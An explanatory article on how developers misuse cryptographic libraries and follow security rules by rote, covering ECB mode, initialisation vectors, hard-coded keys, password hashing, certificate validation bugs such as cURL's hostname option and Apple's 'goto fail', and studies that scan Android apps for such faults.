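# Developers who follow security rules without understanding their purpose

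## What the common cryptographic rules are for

Programmers seldom design their own cryptography. They call library functions and follow rules about when to use them, such as encrypting stored data, hashing passwords and checking the server's certificate. A program can include all of these measures and still protect nothing, because each one works only under conditions that its name doesn't specify. Security researchers have studied how often this happens, and why, by scanning published apps, running experiments and interviewing developers. Some writers on AI safety suspect that companies could apply safety techniques to AI systems in the same way, but others disagree.

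Suppose an app saves its user's password for an online account. The developer knows that the password should not be stored on the phone in readable form, so the app encrypts it with AES, the standard modern cipher. The developer picks ECB (electronic codebook) mode, in which AES encrypts each block of data separately with the same key, and writes the key into the source code as a constant. The saved file looks random, but every copy of the app contains the key. Anyone who takes the app apart can read the key and decrypt the file of any user whose phone they get hold of.

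*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) describes a real app very similar to this one. The app, a bookmark manager with between one and five million installations, kept its users' Google passwords on the phone, encrypted in ECB mode under a constant key. It used DES, which is older and weaker than AES, but AES would not have helped because the key was easy to obtain. Of the 11,748 apps the researchers analysed, 1,905 combined ECB mode with a constant key and broke no other rule on their list.

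The developer of such an app has used encryption without gaining its intended benefit, that a thief who takes the data but not the key learns nothing. This is cryptographic misuse, which means calling a sound cryptographic function in a way that loses the protection it should give. Rote compliance means carrying out a prescribed measure without knowing what threat it answers or what it depends on. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other, so the code alone doesn't show how much its developer understood. Google's licence-checking library for Android broke one of the researchers' rules, but the relevant part is called AESObfuscator, and Egele and colleagues took the name to mean that its developers only wanted to obscure the data. A developer who understands nothing about cryptography can also get a good result from a library with good defaults.

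Egele and colleagues checked for six rules:

1. Do not encrypt in ECB mode.
2. In CBC mode, do not use a non-random initialisation vector.
3. Do not use a constant encryption key.
4. Do not use a constant salt when deriving a key from a password.
5. Do not use fewer than 1,000 iterations when deriving a key from a password.
6. Do not start the random number generator from a fixed seed.

### Block modes and initialisation vectors

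AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and under a given key it always turns the same block into the same output. ECB mode adds nothing to this, so repetition in the message shows up in the ciphertext (the encrypted text). Take a payroll file with one 16-byte entry per employee, where X and Y stand for 16 bytes of apparent noise:

```
message:     SALARY: 00004200 | SALARY: 00004200 | SALARY: 00009100
ciphertext:         X         |         X         |         Y
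```

Suppose a file of salaries is encrypted with ECB, one salary per block. Someone who steals the file cannot read the salaries, but can see that the first two employees earn the same because their encrypted blocks match. If the thief is the first employee, they now know the second employee's salary. If they can also write to the file, they can replace their own block with the third employee's, which holds a higher salary, and ECB will not detect the change.

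ECB is harmless when every message fits in one block and no two messages are identical, though Egele and colleagues point out that a stronger mode would work there too. Many developers used ECB without choosing it. At the time of the study, the Java and Android libraries defaulted to ECB when a programmer asked for "AES" without naming a mode, and the documentation did not mention this.

CBC mode (cipher block chaining) removes the pattern by mixing each block with the encrypted block before it:

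C₁ = E(M₁ ⊕ IV), and after that Cᵢ = E(Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

Here Mᵢ is the i-th block of the message, Cᵢ is the matching block of ciphertext, and E is encryption under the secret key. ⊕ (exclusive or) combines two strings bit by bit, and applying the same string twice cancels it out. The first block has no predecessor, so the program supplies an initialisation vector (IV), which has to be new and random for every message. If the IV is constant, identical messages again give identical ciphertexts, so an eavesdropper can tell when an app sends the same thing twice. Messages that start with the same blocks also give ciphertexts that start the same.

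A changing but predictable IV fails less visibly. Suppose an attacker has seen C₁ = E(M₁ ⊕ V), where V is the IV, and guesses that M₁ was g. If the attacker can predict the next IV, V′, and can get the program to encrypt a chosen text, the attacker submits g ⊕ V ⊕ V′. The program computes E(g ⊕ V ⊕ V′ ⊕ V′), which is E(g ⊕ V), and this equals C₁ exactly when the guess is right. If M₁ has only a few possible values, such as yes or no, the attacker can find it in a few tries.

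Some other modes need only a nonce, a value that never repeats under one key, so a simple counter is enough. *Cryptographic failures*, guidance from OWASP (a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers), makes the same distinction and forbids using an IV twice with the same key.

A developer who knows the reason for a rule can also tell when an exception is safe. Kerberos, a login protocol, uses a fixed IV in CBC mode, but it fills the first block of each message with random data that the receiver discards. This block randomizes the encryption as a random IV would. A developer who copies the fixed IV without the random block loses that protection.

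One open-source password manager in the study gradually came closer to following the rule over two years. Its first versions used AES in ECB mode but put two random bytes before each password. This hid repetition only in the first block, which held the first 14 bytes of the password. A later version switched to CBC and kept the two random bytes but hard-coded the IV, so two equal passwords still had a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the same ciphertext. More recent versions generated a fresh IV each time, but with an ordinary random number generator rather than a cryptographic one. The developer seems to have known from the start that repetition needed to be hidden, but to have been unsure how each component helped hide it.

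### Keys and random seeds

Encrypting data with a secret key stored in a published program doesn't protect it from anyone willing to look for the key. Google's advertising library AdMob encrypted the phone's location with AES in CBC mode and a properly random IV, but it used a constant key, so following the other rules helped little. Public-key encryption is different because the encrypting key is meant to be public, so an app can include it. Android provides a separate store, the KeyStore, for login details that an app has to keep on the phone.

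A fixed seed causes the same problem as a constant key. A software random number generator computes its output from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If an app seeds the generator with a constant, every copy of the app produces the same "random" keys, and an attacker can obtain them by running the same generator with that seed. The keys don't appear in the source code, so a reviewer who only searches for hard-coded keys will miss the fault.

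### Certificate validation

A program can encrypt its network traffic correctly and still send it to the wrong party. Certificates exist to prevent this. A server's certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a hostname, such as bank.example. To validate it, the program follows a series of signatures (the chain of trust) from the certificate up to an authority the device already trusts, and checks that the hostname in the certificate matches the server it meant to reach.

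Suppose somebody who runs a café's wifi intercepts a program's connection to bank.example and answers in the bank's place. If the program doesn't check the chain of trust, the interceptor can present a certificate for bank.example that they signed themselves. If the program checks the chain but not the hostname, the interceptor can register another domain, obtain a genuine certificate for it, and present that. The program will accept it because the signatures are valid, even though the certificate belongs to a different site.

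Either way, the interceptor can decrypt the traffic, read or change it, then re-encrypt it and pass it to the real bank, while both ends see a working encrypted connection. *A02:2021*, the entry on cryptographic failures in OWASP's list of web security risks, gives the example of an interceptor changing the recipient of a money transfer.

### Stored passwords

Developers sometimes call passwords "encrypted" when they mean encoded or hashed. Encoding rewrites data in a different alphabet without using a secret, so anyone can reverse it. Base64, for example, turns `hunter2` into `aHVudGVyMg==`. Encryption uses a key, and anyone who has the key can reverse it. Hashing computes a fixed-length value from the input, and the only practical way to recover the input is to hash guesses until one matches.

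A login server only needs to check whether the password someone typed is correct, which it can do by hashing that password and comparing the result with the stored hash. *Hashes, passwords, and MACs* points out that if the server encrypts passwords instead, anyone who holds the key can recover all of them. A thief who has broken into the server may well find the key there. A password manager has to recover the original passwords, so the secure-coding guideline from SEI, a software engineering institute, exempts it from the hashing rule.

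The threat to hashed passwords is a thief who has a copy of the password table and plenty of time. The thief can guess without going through a login page that limits attempts, and ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed to be fast, so the thief can test billions of guesses per second. Salting and deliberately slow hash functions each increase the computation needed to crack the passwords in the table.

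A salt is a random value, different for each user, that the server mixes into the password before hashing and stores unencrypted beside the hash. Without salts, the thief can hash a dictionary of likely passwords once, or download a precomputed table, and look up every user's hash in it. If the dictionary has N entries and each guess takes c rounds of hashing, building the table takes cN rounds. With separate salts, the thief has to start again for each of n users, which takes ncN rounds. With a constant salt, the thief has to build a new table for the app, but that one table covers every user, so the work is cN rounds again. Egele and colleagues treat a constant salt as equivalent to none.

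The iteration count, c, is the number of rounds. PBKDF2, a widely used method, runs the hash c times and feeds each result into the next round. Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues (2010) write in *Recommendation for Password-Based Key Derivation* that this increases the work of a dictionary attack from 2ᵗ operations to c·2ᵗ for a password with t bits of unpredictability. Each login takes c rounds, and so does each of a thief's guesses. A machine that computes a billion hashes per second gets through ten million guesses in a hundredth of a second at one round each. At 1,000 rounds it needs at least ten seconds, and at 600,000 rounds at least an hour and forty minutes. If the salts differ, it needs that long for each user. PBKDF2 can also turn a password into an encryption key, the use that Egele and colleagues checked.

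### How the iteration rule aged

SandboxAQ's *Password-based Key Derivation* traces the minimum of 1,000 iterations to a standard of September 2000 and gives OWASP's figure for 2015 as 10,000. By May 2023 OWASP recommended 600,000 with SHA-256, according to the documentation of AQtive Guard, a SandboxAQ product. In *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage*, a working draft at the internet standards body IETF, Whited (2026) keeps 600,000 as the minimum for PBKDF2 but prefers Argon2id, a newer method that also makes each guess use a lot of memory.

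A developer who sets 1,000 iterations today is following a rule that was once good advice, but OWASP's current minimum is 600 times as high. The comparison is a little rough because the hash function has also changed, and OWASP's figure is for stored passwords while the rule from Egele and colleagues is for derived keys, though the attacker does the same thing in both cases.

The reason for the number was published in the standard that recommends it. Sönmez Turan and colleagues, writing for NIST, the US standards institute, tell developers to set the iteration count as large as users will tolerate, and only then recommend at least 1,000, mentioning ten million for especially critical keys. They consider a one-second wait reasonable when a laptop unlocks its disk at startup, and a quarter of a second when the user has to wait many times an hour. But an appendix lists "as large as possible"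 among the requirements that NIST's testing programmes do not cover, whereas anyone can check for a specific number. Egele and colleagues set their scanner's threshold at 1,000 because the standard did, so if run unchanged today, it would still pass an app that uses 1,000.

NIST (2023) decided to revise the 2010 recommendation and to approve a memory-hard method, but in late July 2026 its website still listed the 2010 text by Sönmez Turan and colleagues as the only version. NIST's newer rules for login systems, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, date from July 2025 and give no iteration count. They call for as much computation as is practical, increased over time as computers get faster. For approved methods, though, they refer readers to the latest revision of the 2010 document, where a developer who just wants an iteration count will find 1,000.

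Putting a date on the number helps somewhat. A guide to the data-routing software NiFi, distributed by Cloudera, recommends 160,000 iterations as of February 2016 and tells readers to double the figure every two years. That schedule gives 5.12 million by February 2026, more than eight times the number Whited recommends, so it has drifted too, though in the safer direction. Developers also have a practical reason to keep an old number. DevExpress' *Application Security* (2026) announces a new default of 600,000 for the company's developer tools and warns that customers may have to migrate their existing password hashes.

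Advice about CBC has also changed. In 2013 Egele and colleagues suggested CBC with a random IV as a sensible default. OWASP's *MASTG-MITIG-0005* now recommends avoiding CBC in favour of modes such as AES-GCM, which also detect tampering, and NIST wants the default to be a mode that both encrypts and detects tampering. The concern is the padding-oracle attack, in which an attacker sends altered ciphertexts to a server. If the server's responses reveal whether the padding at the end of the message decrypted correctly, the attacker can work out the message byte by byte.

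GCM requires that the nonce never repeat. A developer who moves old code from CBC to GCM but keeps the fixed IV makes the code less secure. The fixed IV revealed which messages began alike under CBC, but under GCM it lets an eavesdropper combine two ciphertexts to get the exclusive-or of the two messages, from which the eavesdropper can often recover ordinary text.

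## Why insecure code passes its tests

Developers usually test an encryption function by encrypting a message, decrypting the result and checking that the original comes back. This is a functional test, which checks that a program does what it should on expected input. An app that uses ECB mode and a key written into its source code passes this test. Encryption and decryption functions that both return their input unchanged would pass too.

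Egele and colleagues write the condition behind this test as D(E(M)) = M, where E encrypts the message M and D decrypts it. This condition doesn't involve an attacker. Secrecy depends on what someone without the key can learn from the ciphertext, even if that person can have messages of their choice encrypted, so successful decryption is no evidence of it.

### The IND-CPA game

Cryptographers define this kind of secrecy with a game called IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), which an attacker plays against a referee:

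1. The referee picks a random secret key and flips a coin to get b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, M₀ and M₁.
3. The referee encrypts M₀ if b is 0 and M₁ if b is 1, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker can repeat steps 2 and 3 with new pairs, while b and the key stay the same.
5. The attacker guesses b.

Someone who ignores the ciphertexts and guesses will be right half the time. The encryption is secure in this sense if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better. Real attackers can often choose the messages, as this test allows, for example by sending someone an email that their app then encrypts.

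An attacker can always win this game against ECB. Let A and B be two different 16-byte blocks. The attacker submits AB as M₀ and AA as M₁. ECB encrypts equal blocks to equal ciphertext blocks and different blocks to different ones, so the two halves of the ciphertext match if and only if b is 1. The attacker can therefore determine b from a single pair of messages without learning the key.

CBC with a constant IV resists that pair because it mixes the first encrypted block into the second. The attacker can still break it by submitting two pairs. The first is A and A, so the referee must return the encryption of A whichever way the coin fell. The second is A and B. If the same ciphertext comes back, b is 0, and otherwise b is 1. This attack works against any method whose output depends only on the key and the message. Egele and colleagues cite the general theorem that a secure method must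 either use randomness or keep a record that changes between messages.

If the key is hard-coded, the attacker can take it from the app and decrypt the referee's first answer, even if the app uses CBC with a perfectly random IV.

CBC with a secret key and a random IV is provably secure in this game if the underlying cipher is sound. But the attacker only chooses messages and reads ciphertexts, so the proof doesn't cover padding-oracle attacks.

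### Turning the attacks into tests

A developer who knows these attacks can write tests based on them. One test encrypts AA and checks that the two ciphertext blocks differ. Another encrypts the same message twice and checks that the results differ. To look for a shared key, the developer can install the app on two phones and check that one can't decrypt the other's data. The table shows the result of each test on a program with a single fault.

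| Fault | Encrypt, then decrypt | Encrypt AA | Encrypt twice | Decrypt on a second phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| CBC with a constant IV | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Hard-coded key | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| CBC with a changing but predictable IV | missed | missed | missed | missed |

The usual test misses all four faults, and the other tests also miss a predictable IV. To write a useful test, the developer needs to know what an attacker would look for, and a developer who knew that ECB repeats blocks would probably not have chosen it. Tests like these are therefore better at catching slips, or faults in somebody else's code, than at making up for gaps in the tester's knowledge.

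Some functional tests even fail when insecure code is corrected. Developers often store a program's output and check that later versions still produce it. With a constant IV, the ciphertext stays the same and the test passes. If someone replaces it with a random IV, the ciphertext changes on every run and the test fails.

### Rare inputs and untried inputs

Running more tests can still miss the inputs that make a program misbehave. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a program that takes one kilobyte of input. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a random input has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of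 them.

A tester trying a billion random inputs per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ by now, with around a 1 in 10²²⁷³ chance of having found a single bad one. An attacker who understands the program doesn't need to sample at random and may be able to work out a bad input from the code. Yudkowsky's character Coral, a security professional, says the attacker's intelligence matters less than that something is selecting for the unusual states. Even a clever attacker gains nothing if the program has no bad states.

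The calculation applies to faults that only rare inputs trigger, but many cryptographic mistakes are much easier to trigger. A few tests would expose ECB mode or a missing hostname check if the tester thought to try the right kind of input or look at the right part of the output.

### The cURL hostname option

In 2012 Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, examined how programs other than web browsers validate certificates. One was a library that Amazon gave to online shops for sending customers' payment details to its servers. The library was written in the language PHP and made its connections through cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its developers set both of cURL's certificate options to "true":

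```
VERIFYPEER = true     checks the chain of trust; takes true or false
VERIFYHOST = true     checks the hostname; takes 0, 1 or 2
```

PHP turned the `VERIFYHOST` value "true" into 1, which made cURL check only that the certificate contained some name, whether or not it was Amazon's. The correct value was 2, the default, so the library would have been secure if the developers had left the line out.

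PayPal made the same mistake when it tried to fix one of its PHP libraries. An earlier version had turned both checks off. The version of 27 April 2012 set both to "true", which restored the chain-of-trust check but left the hostname check ineffective.

A payment to the real server worked under either setting, because the real certificate has the right name. The researchers instead diverted each program's traffic to an attack server, which offered it three certificates in turn:

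- a self-signed certificate with the right hostname
- a self-signed certificate with the wrong hostname
- a genuine certificate, from a trusted authority, for the domain AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us.

Amazon's PHP library checked the chain of trust but did not check hostnames correctly, so only a trusted certificate issued for a different hostname would expose the fault. A developer who tried a self-signed certificate would have seen the library reject it and might have concluded that validation was fine. The text browser Lynx checked hostnames correctly but accepted some certificates from untrusted signers, so a self-signed certificate with the right name would expose its fault. The instant messenger Trillian accepted any certificate.

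Georgiev and colleagues concluded that developers had obviously never tested many of the programs with any certificate other than the intended server's. Testing sometimes even caused the problem, because developers turned validation off to use a test server with a self-signed certificate and then forgot to turn it back on. The researchers suspected that this had happened in the Android app of Chase, a large US bank, where the code returned before reaching the check. They recommended adding the test server's certificate authority to a temporary list of trusted authorities, so that developers can leave validation on.

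The researchers blamed most of the faults on confusing library interfaces and called cURL's "almost perversely bad". Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, rejects this in his 2025 blog post *disabling cert checks*, though he calls the old setting of 1 "silly". He says it was a kind of debugging mode that warned about a mismatch and let the connection through. In December 2012 cURL began to treat 1 as an error and keep the previous value. Since 2019 it has treated 1 the same as 2, so the line that made Amazon's library insecure would now do what its developers intended.

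Stenberg offers evidence that developers turn the checks off even when the option is clear. In February 2025 he searched GitHub for lines that set `VERIFYPEER` to false or 0, and got about 140,000 matches for one form and 153,000 for the other. He notes that some of these uses are legitimate. The counts suggest that a better interface wouldn't solve the whole problem, but they concern people who switched a check off on purpose, whereas the Amazon and PayPal developers were trying to switch one on.

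### Apple's "goto fail"

In February 2014 Apple fixed a fault in the code that iPhones, iPads and Macs used for secure connections. *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a post on the blog ImperialViolet by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chromium browser, explains the fault. When a device connects to a server, the server often sends a temporary key and signs it with the private key that belongs to its certificate. The signature shows that the server owns the certificate. The certificate alone proves little, because servers send their certificates to everyone who connects and anyone can copy one.

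Apple's code prepared the data, checked the signature and jumped to a label called `fail` if anything went wrong. Someone or something had duplicated one of the jumps. In simplified form:

```
if (preparing the data gave an error)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if (the signature is wrong)
    goto fail;
...
fail:
    return err;
```

Only the first jump belongs to the "if" above it. The second looks as though it does, but it runs every time, so the program never reached the signature check. The variable `err` still held "no error" from the last successful step. An interceptor could present a bank's real certificate and sign with any key or none, and the program would accept the connection.

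Connections to honest servers worked exactly as before, since a valid signature and a skipped check both end in "no error". According to Bland's *Finding More Than One Worm in the Apple*, the fault lasted about 17 months and affected hundreds of millions of devices. Nobody outside Apple knows how the extra line got there, though most commentators blame an editing or merging accident. Unlike the cURL mistake, the extra line doesn't suggest that anyone misunderstood what the check was for. Ordinary use revealed neither fault because honest servers don't send bad certificates or bad signatures.

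Langley put up a test page whose server sent the correct certificates but signed with an unrelated key. Any device that loaded the page had the bug. This is a negative test, which checks that a program rejects what it should reject. *How to build your own test for Apple's TLS authentication bug* (2014) shows how to set up a similar server by changing two lines of OpenSSL, a common encryption library.

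Langley thought Apple would have had difficulty testing for the fault because the check comes so deep in the exchange between device and server. The tester would need a separate implementation of the whole protocol that could send invalid messages on request. Bland, a former Google engineer who had worked on testing there, wrote a test to show that it was not difficult. Apple's file contained six copies of nearly the same steps. He moved them into one function and made each step fail in turn, and the test showed that the function reported success when it should have reported failure. He says this took a couple of hours, though he had never seen the code before.

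Bland's couple of hours are less impressive because he already knew where the fault was. But a tester can make each step fail in turn without knowing which one is broken. Langley's objection applies to testing the protocol from outside, whereas Bland tested one function on its own.

There were other ways to find the fault. Wheeler (2014), in *The Apple goto fail vulnerability*, points out that measuring which lines the tests executed would have shown that the lines after the extra jump never ran. A compiler can also warn about code that the program can't reach. GCC, one of the most common compilers, once had an option for this, but its developers removed the feature and left the option, which GCC then silently ignored. A programmer who used it could have believed that GCC was still checking for unreachable code.

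### What negative tests catch and what they miss

Security-critical libraries had few negative tests at the time of *Using Frankencerts*. According to a slide deck on the paper, six libraries for secure connections came with between nine and 54 test certificates each. OpenSSL had 44, and two others had nine each. Most of these certificates were well formed, so they mainly tested whether the libraries accepted good input.

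Writing bad certificates by hand is slow, and generating them at random rarely works because almost no random string is a certificate. In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014), Brubaker, Jana and colleagues collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet, cut them into parts, and recombined the parts, with some artificial ones, into 8,127,600 "frankencerts". A frankencert has the structure of a certificate but may break the rules about what the parts mean.

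The researchers then needed to know which frankencerts a library should reject. Writing a program to decide would have meant reimplementing certificate validation, with a good chance of adding new bugs. Instead, they gave each frankencert to eight libraries and looked for disagreements. If one library accepts a certificate and another rejects it, usually at least one of them is wrong. They found 208 distinct patterns of disagreement and traced them to 15 causes.

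One of the faults was in GnuTLS, a library that was supposed to accept an old type of certificate only from authorities that the device already trusted. Because two settings didn't match, it also accepted authority certificates of that type sent by a malicious server. None of the 243,246 real certificates triggered the fault, though an attacker could have made one that did. This fault is much closer to Yudkowsky's rare input than the cURL mistake is, and it could easily have gone unnoticed through years of ordinary use.

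The method can't find a mistake that all eight libraries share, because they will all give the same wrong answer. It also wouldn't have found "goto fail", which Brubaker and colleagues mention as a separate kind of fault. Apple's devices validated the certificate but failed to check that the server owned it.

Google's Project Wycheproof tests cryptographic libraries for published attacks. Bleichenbacher and Duong (2016), in *Project Wycheproof*, announced more than 80 test cases, which had found over 40 bugs. In some widely used implementations, the bugs let them recover the private key. They also warned, as the security company Pindrop reported, that passing shows only that a library resists the attacks the tests cover. New attacks keep appearing, so the tests need updating.

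Wycheproof and frankencerts both test libraries, but Egele's and Georgiev's teams found misuse mostly in the programs that called libraries. A library can implement ECB correctly and pass every test of it, but an app that uses ECB will still be insecure. Likewise, cURL's hostname check could work correctly even though Amazon's developers had turned it off.

A negative test also misses a fault if it imitates the wrong attacker. The obvious negative test for a login page is to enter a wrong password and check that the page refuses it. A server passes this test even if it stores passwords in readable text or uses a fast hash without a salt. Those faults help a thief who has the password table, so a tester has to look at what the server stores to find them.

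Wheeler considers thorough negative testing essential for security code but warns against relying on it alone. Such testing finds a fairly narrow range of faults, and any method that works by running the program can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

### Scoring AI-written code

The same gap affects how researchers measure the quality of code that language models write. If they only run functional tests, a model gets full marks for a web service that works for its users but also lets an attacker in. *BaxBench* (2025), a set of programming tasks for comparing models, therefore tests both function and security. In its 392 tasks, models write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, for 28 scenarios in each of 14 programming frameworks.

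The researchers tested 11 models and found that even the leading ones rarely produced backends that were both correct and secure. They consider meeting both standards a minimum requirement for using a model to write production code. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones.

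## Scans of published software for broken cryptographic rules

Much of the evidence that developers misuse cryptography comes from programs that search published software for known mistakes. These programs must determine which keys, modes and other values an app passes to its cryptographic functions, either by analyzing the app's code (a static scan) or by running the app (a dynamic scan).

### How a static scan traces a value

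Searching for suspicious words in the code doesn't get far, because a key or a mode often reaches the cryptographic function through several variables. Take these four lines of Java:

```
1  String secret = "k9Fq27LmZx41TbWe";
2  byte[] bytes = secret.getBytes();
3  SecretKeySpec key = new SecretKeySpec(bytes, "AES");
4  Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
```

CryptoLint, the scanner that Egele and colleagues built for their study of Android apps, starts at calls like the one on line 3 and works backwards, a technique called program slicing. It keeps a list of values it still has to trace. At line 3 the list contains `bytes`. Line 2 computes `bytes` from `secret`, so the scanner replaces `bytes` with `secret`. Line 1 sets `secret` to a fixed text, which empties the list. The key depends only on constants, so CryptoLint reports a constant key. If line 1 had read the secret from the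 keyboard, the key would have depended on a value that varies, and CryptoLint would not have reported it. Line 4 needs no tracing because it selects AES without naming a mode, which on Android meant ECB.

If a value comes from another part of the program, CryptoLint traces it there using a map of which functions can call which. It works on compiled apps, so it doesn't need their source code. It failed on about 3,400 of the 15,134 apps, mostly because the analysis took more than half an hour.

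Tracing shows only where a value came from. CryptoLint can detect a constant IV, but not whether a changing IV is predictable. It would also flag the fixed IV in Kerberos, even though that one is safe.

### How a dynamic scan differs

In *CRYLOGGER*, Piccolboni, Di Guglielmo and colleagues (2020) modified the cryptographic library to record the values apps passed to it. They ran each app while a tool called Monkey tapped the screen at random, then checked the log against 26 rules. They scanned 1,780 popular Android apps collected in September and October 2019, and report that the results confirmed those of earlier static scans.

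The log contains the values the app actually used, which allows more precise rules. CryptoLint flags any block cipher in ECB mode, while Crylogger also records how many blocks the app encrypted and flags ECB only if there was more than one.

A dynamic scan misses any code that doesn't run. If Monkey never gets past an app's login page, the scan can't check the code behind it. A static scan also checks code that can never run. Piccolboni and colleagues compared Crylogger with CryptoGuard, one of the best static scanners, on 150 apps. Each tool found misuse that the other missed, and for some rules, many of CryptoGuard's reports were about insecure code that the app could never run.

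### The share of apps that broke a rule

Egele and colleagues downloaded 145,095 apps from Google Play between May and July 2012. They excluded those that used no cryptography, or used it only inside 11 common libraries. Of the 11,748 apps they then successfully analysed with CryptoLint, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of the six rules.

| Rule broken | Apps | Share of 11,748 |
|---|---|---|
| ECB mode, by default | 5,656 | 48% |
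| ECB mode, named in the code | 2,000 | 17% |
| Constant key | 3,644 | 31% |
| Constant IV in CBC mode | 1,932 | 16% |
| Fewer than 1,000 iterations | 1,636 | 14% |
| Fixed seed | 1,629 | 14% |
| Constant salt | 1,574 | 13% |
| None | 1,421 | 12% |

Many apps broke more than one rule. Of the 1,629 apps with a fixed seed, 1,588 also used ECB and broke no other rule. Only 65% of all the apps used ECB, so developers probably didn't make the two mistakes independently. Shared libraries or copied code would better explain the overlap.

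The 88% figure covers only apps that use cryptography. The same 10,327 apps are about 7% of everything the researchers downloaded. The difference matters when comparing scans. *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, 2012) describes a scan for broken certificate validation. *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications* (Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov, 2018) reports that this scan covered 13,500 popular free apps, and that 8% were potentially exploitable because they misused the functions for secure connections. That 8% is a share of all the apps scanned, so comparing it with the 88% doesn't show that developers handled certificates eleven times better than encryption.

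Later scans of programs that use cryptography also found high rates of misuse. In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) scanned 936 open-source Java projects, most of them developed by company employees. Of the 210 that used cryptography, 185 (again 88%) had at least one misuse. In an undergraduate thesis, *Static and Dynamic Analysis in Cryptographic-API Misuse Detection of Mobile Application*, Li (2021) reports misuse in 93.3% of 1,003 popular Android apps.

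The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the scans used different rules. Wickert and colleagues count anything under 10,000 iterations as a weakness, so an app with 5,000 would fail their check but pass CryptoLint's. A scanner with more rules, or stricter ones, tends to flag more programs even if the programs are no worse.

### Violations that come from libraries

An app usually contains a lot of code its developer didn't write, such as libraries for showing adverts or taking payments. Muslukhov and colleagues built a scanner called BinSight, which checks the same six rules as CryptoLint and also works out whether each violation is in a library or in the app's own code. It relies mainly on the names of code packages, which were enough to identify the source of 97.5% of cryptographic calls in their largest sample.

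A later study covered about 132,000 apps: 10,990 from Egele's 2012 collection, 4,280 from the top-100 lists of 2015, and 117,320 chosen at random in 2016. In the 2016 sample, libraries made about 91% of the calls to cryptographic functions, and apps' own code made about 5%. Libraries were the only source of violations in 89.5% of the apps that had any. Egele's team had tried to remove the effect of libraries from the 2012 sample, but their list of 11 libraries left out 249 others, and libraries were still the only source in 70% of the apps with violations.

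If one library developer hard-codes a key and a thousand apps include the library, the scan counts a thousand apps, so the 88% in the original study isn't the share of developers who made a mistake. For this reason, Muslukhov and colleagues also counted individual calls. About 28% of calls broke a rule in both 2012 and 2016, while the share of apps with a violation was 94.5% in 2012 and 92.4% in 2016.

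Violation rates for individual rules changed much more. Between 2012 and 2016, the share of relevant calls that used ECB fell from 53% to 29%. Constant IVs rose from 31% to 71% of relevant calls, and constant keys from 45% to 57%. Fixed seeds, constant salts and low iteration counts became less common.

Muslukhov and colleagues suggest that developers tried to stop using ECB but replaced it incorrectly. Android's programming tool had begun to warn against ECB after Egele's study, and the researchers found many invalid suggestions online for fixing the warning. If this explanation is right, developers complied by rote, switching to CBC because of the warning without knowing that CBC needs a random IV.

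The numbers support this less well than they seem to. In apps' own code, the use of ECB and constant IVs both fell. The rise in constant IVs came from libraries, and the most common library in the 2016 sample, part of Google's Play services, used both a constant IV and a constant key. That library didn't appear in the 2012 sample at all. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether constant keys became more or less common in apps' own code.)

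*Tracing Cryptographic Agility in Android and iOS Apps*, by Heid, Heider and colleagues, compared the 2019 and 2022 versions of apps from the top 2,000 in each store. The share of Android apps using ECB continued to fall, from 48.9% to 32.3%, while the share of iPhone apps using it rose from 12% to 16%.

Libraries also account for most changes in ECB use. When an Android app stopped using ECB, a library was responsible in 95% of cases, nearly always Google's advertising library. Apps that started using ECB had mostly added a new library that used it. Few of these changes show that an app's developer had learned anything about block modes. Changes in apps' own code were more encouraging, with 40 moves away from ECB and 10 towards it.

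### Rules that scanners apply without their purpose

A scanner can make the same kind of mistake as a developer who follows a rule by rote. Java programs specify a cipher with a label such as `AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding`, which gives the algorithm, mode and padding. Labels for RSA, a public-key encryption method, often start with `RSA/ECB`. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues explain in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) that the library ignores the mode in these labels, so the mode doesn't affect security. A scanner that flagged every label containing "ECB" would wrongly report these RSA labels as faults.

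The label `AES` doesn't contain "ECB" but in practice selects ECB mode. Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, found that two scanners, LGTM and GitHub's code-scanning service, missed this because their shared rules treated plain `AES` as safe. Even the OWASP Benchmark, a standard set of test cases for evaluating scanners, listed AES in ECB mode as secure until someone reported the error in March 2020.

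Hash functions cause a larger number of doubtful reports. Attackers can construct two different inputs with the same MD5 hash, so MD5 is unsafe for purposes such as digital signatures. But programs also use hashes to detect accidental changes. In the sample that Wickert and colleagues examined by hand, the machine-learning library deeplearning4j used MD5 to check that a list of numbers hadn't changed during a calculation, and another project used it to detect changes to a file's contents. Replacing MD5 in these two cases would satisfy the rule but wouldn't improve security.

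About 23% of the sampled reports about Java's hashing class were harmless for this reason. Heid and colleagues found MD5 and SHA-1, another outdated hash function, in most of the apps they scanned and called this alarming. But they counted function names and didn't examine what the apps used the hashes for.

Purpose matters even more for the BinSight results. Muslukhov and colleagues manually examined five of the most common libraries. One, from Google's Play services, used a constant key and IV to decrypt a small piece of program code and some names the code used. The researchers concluded that Google only meant to make the code harder to read, and call the finding a functional false positive.

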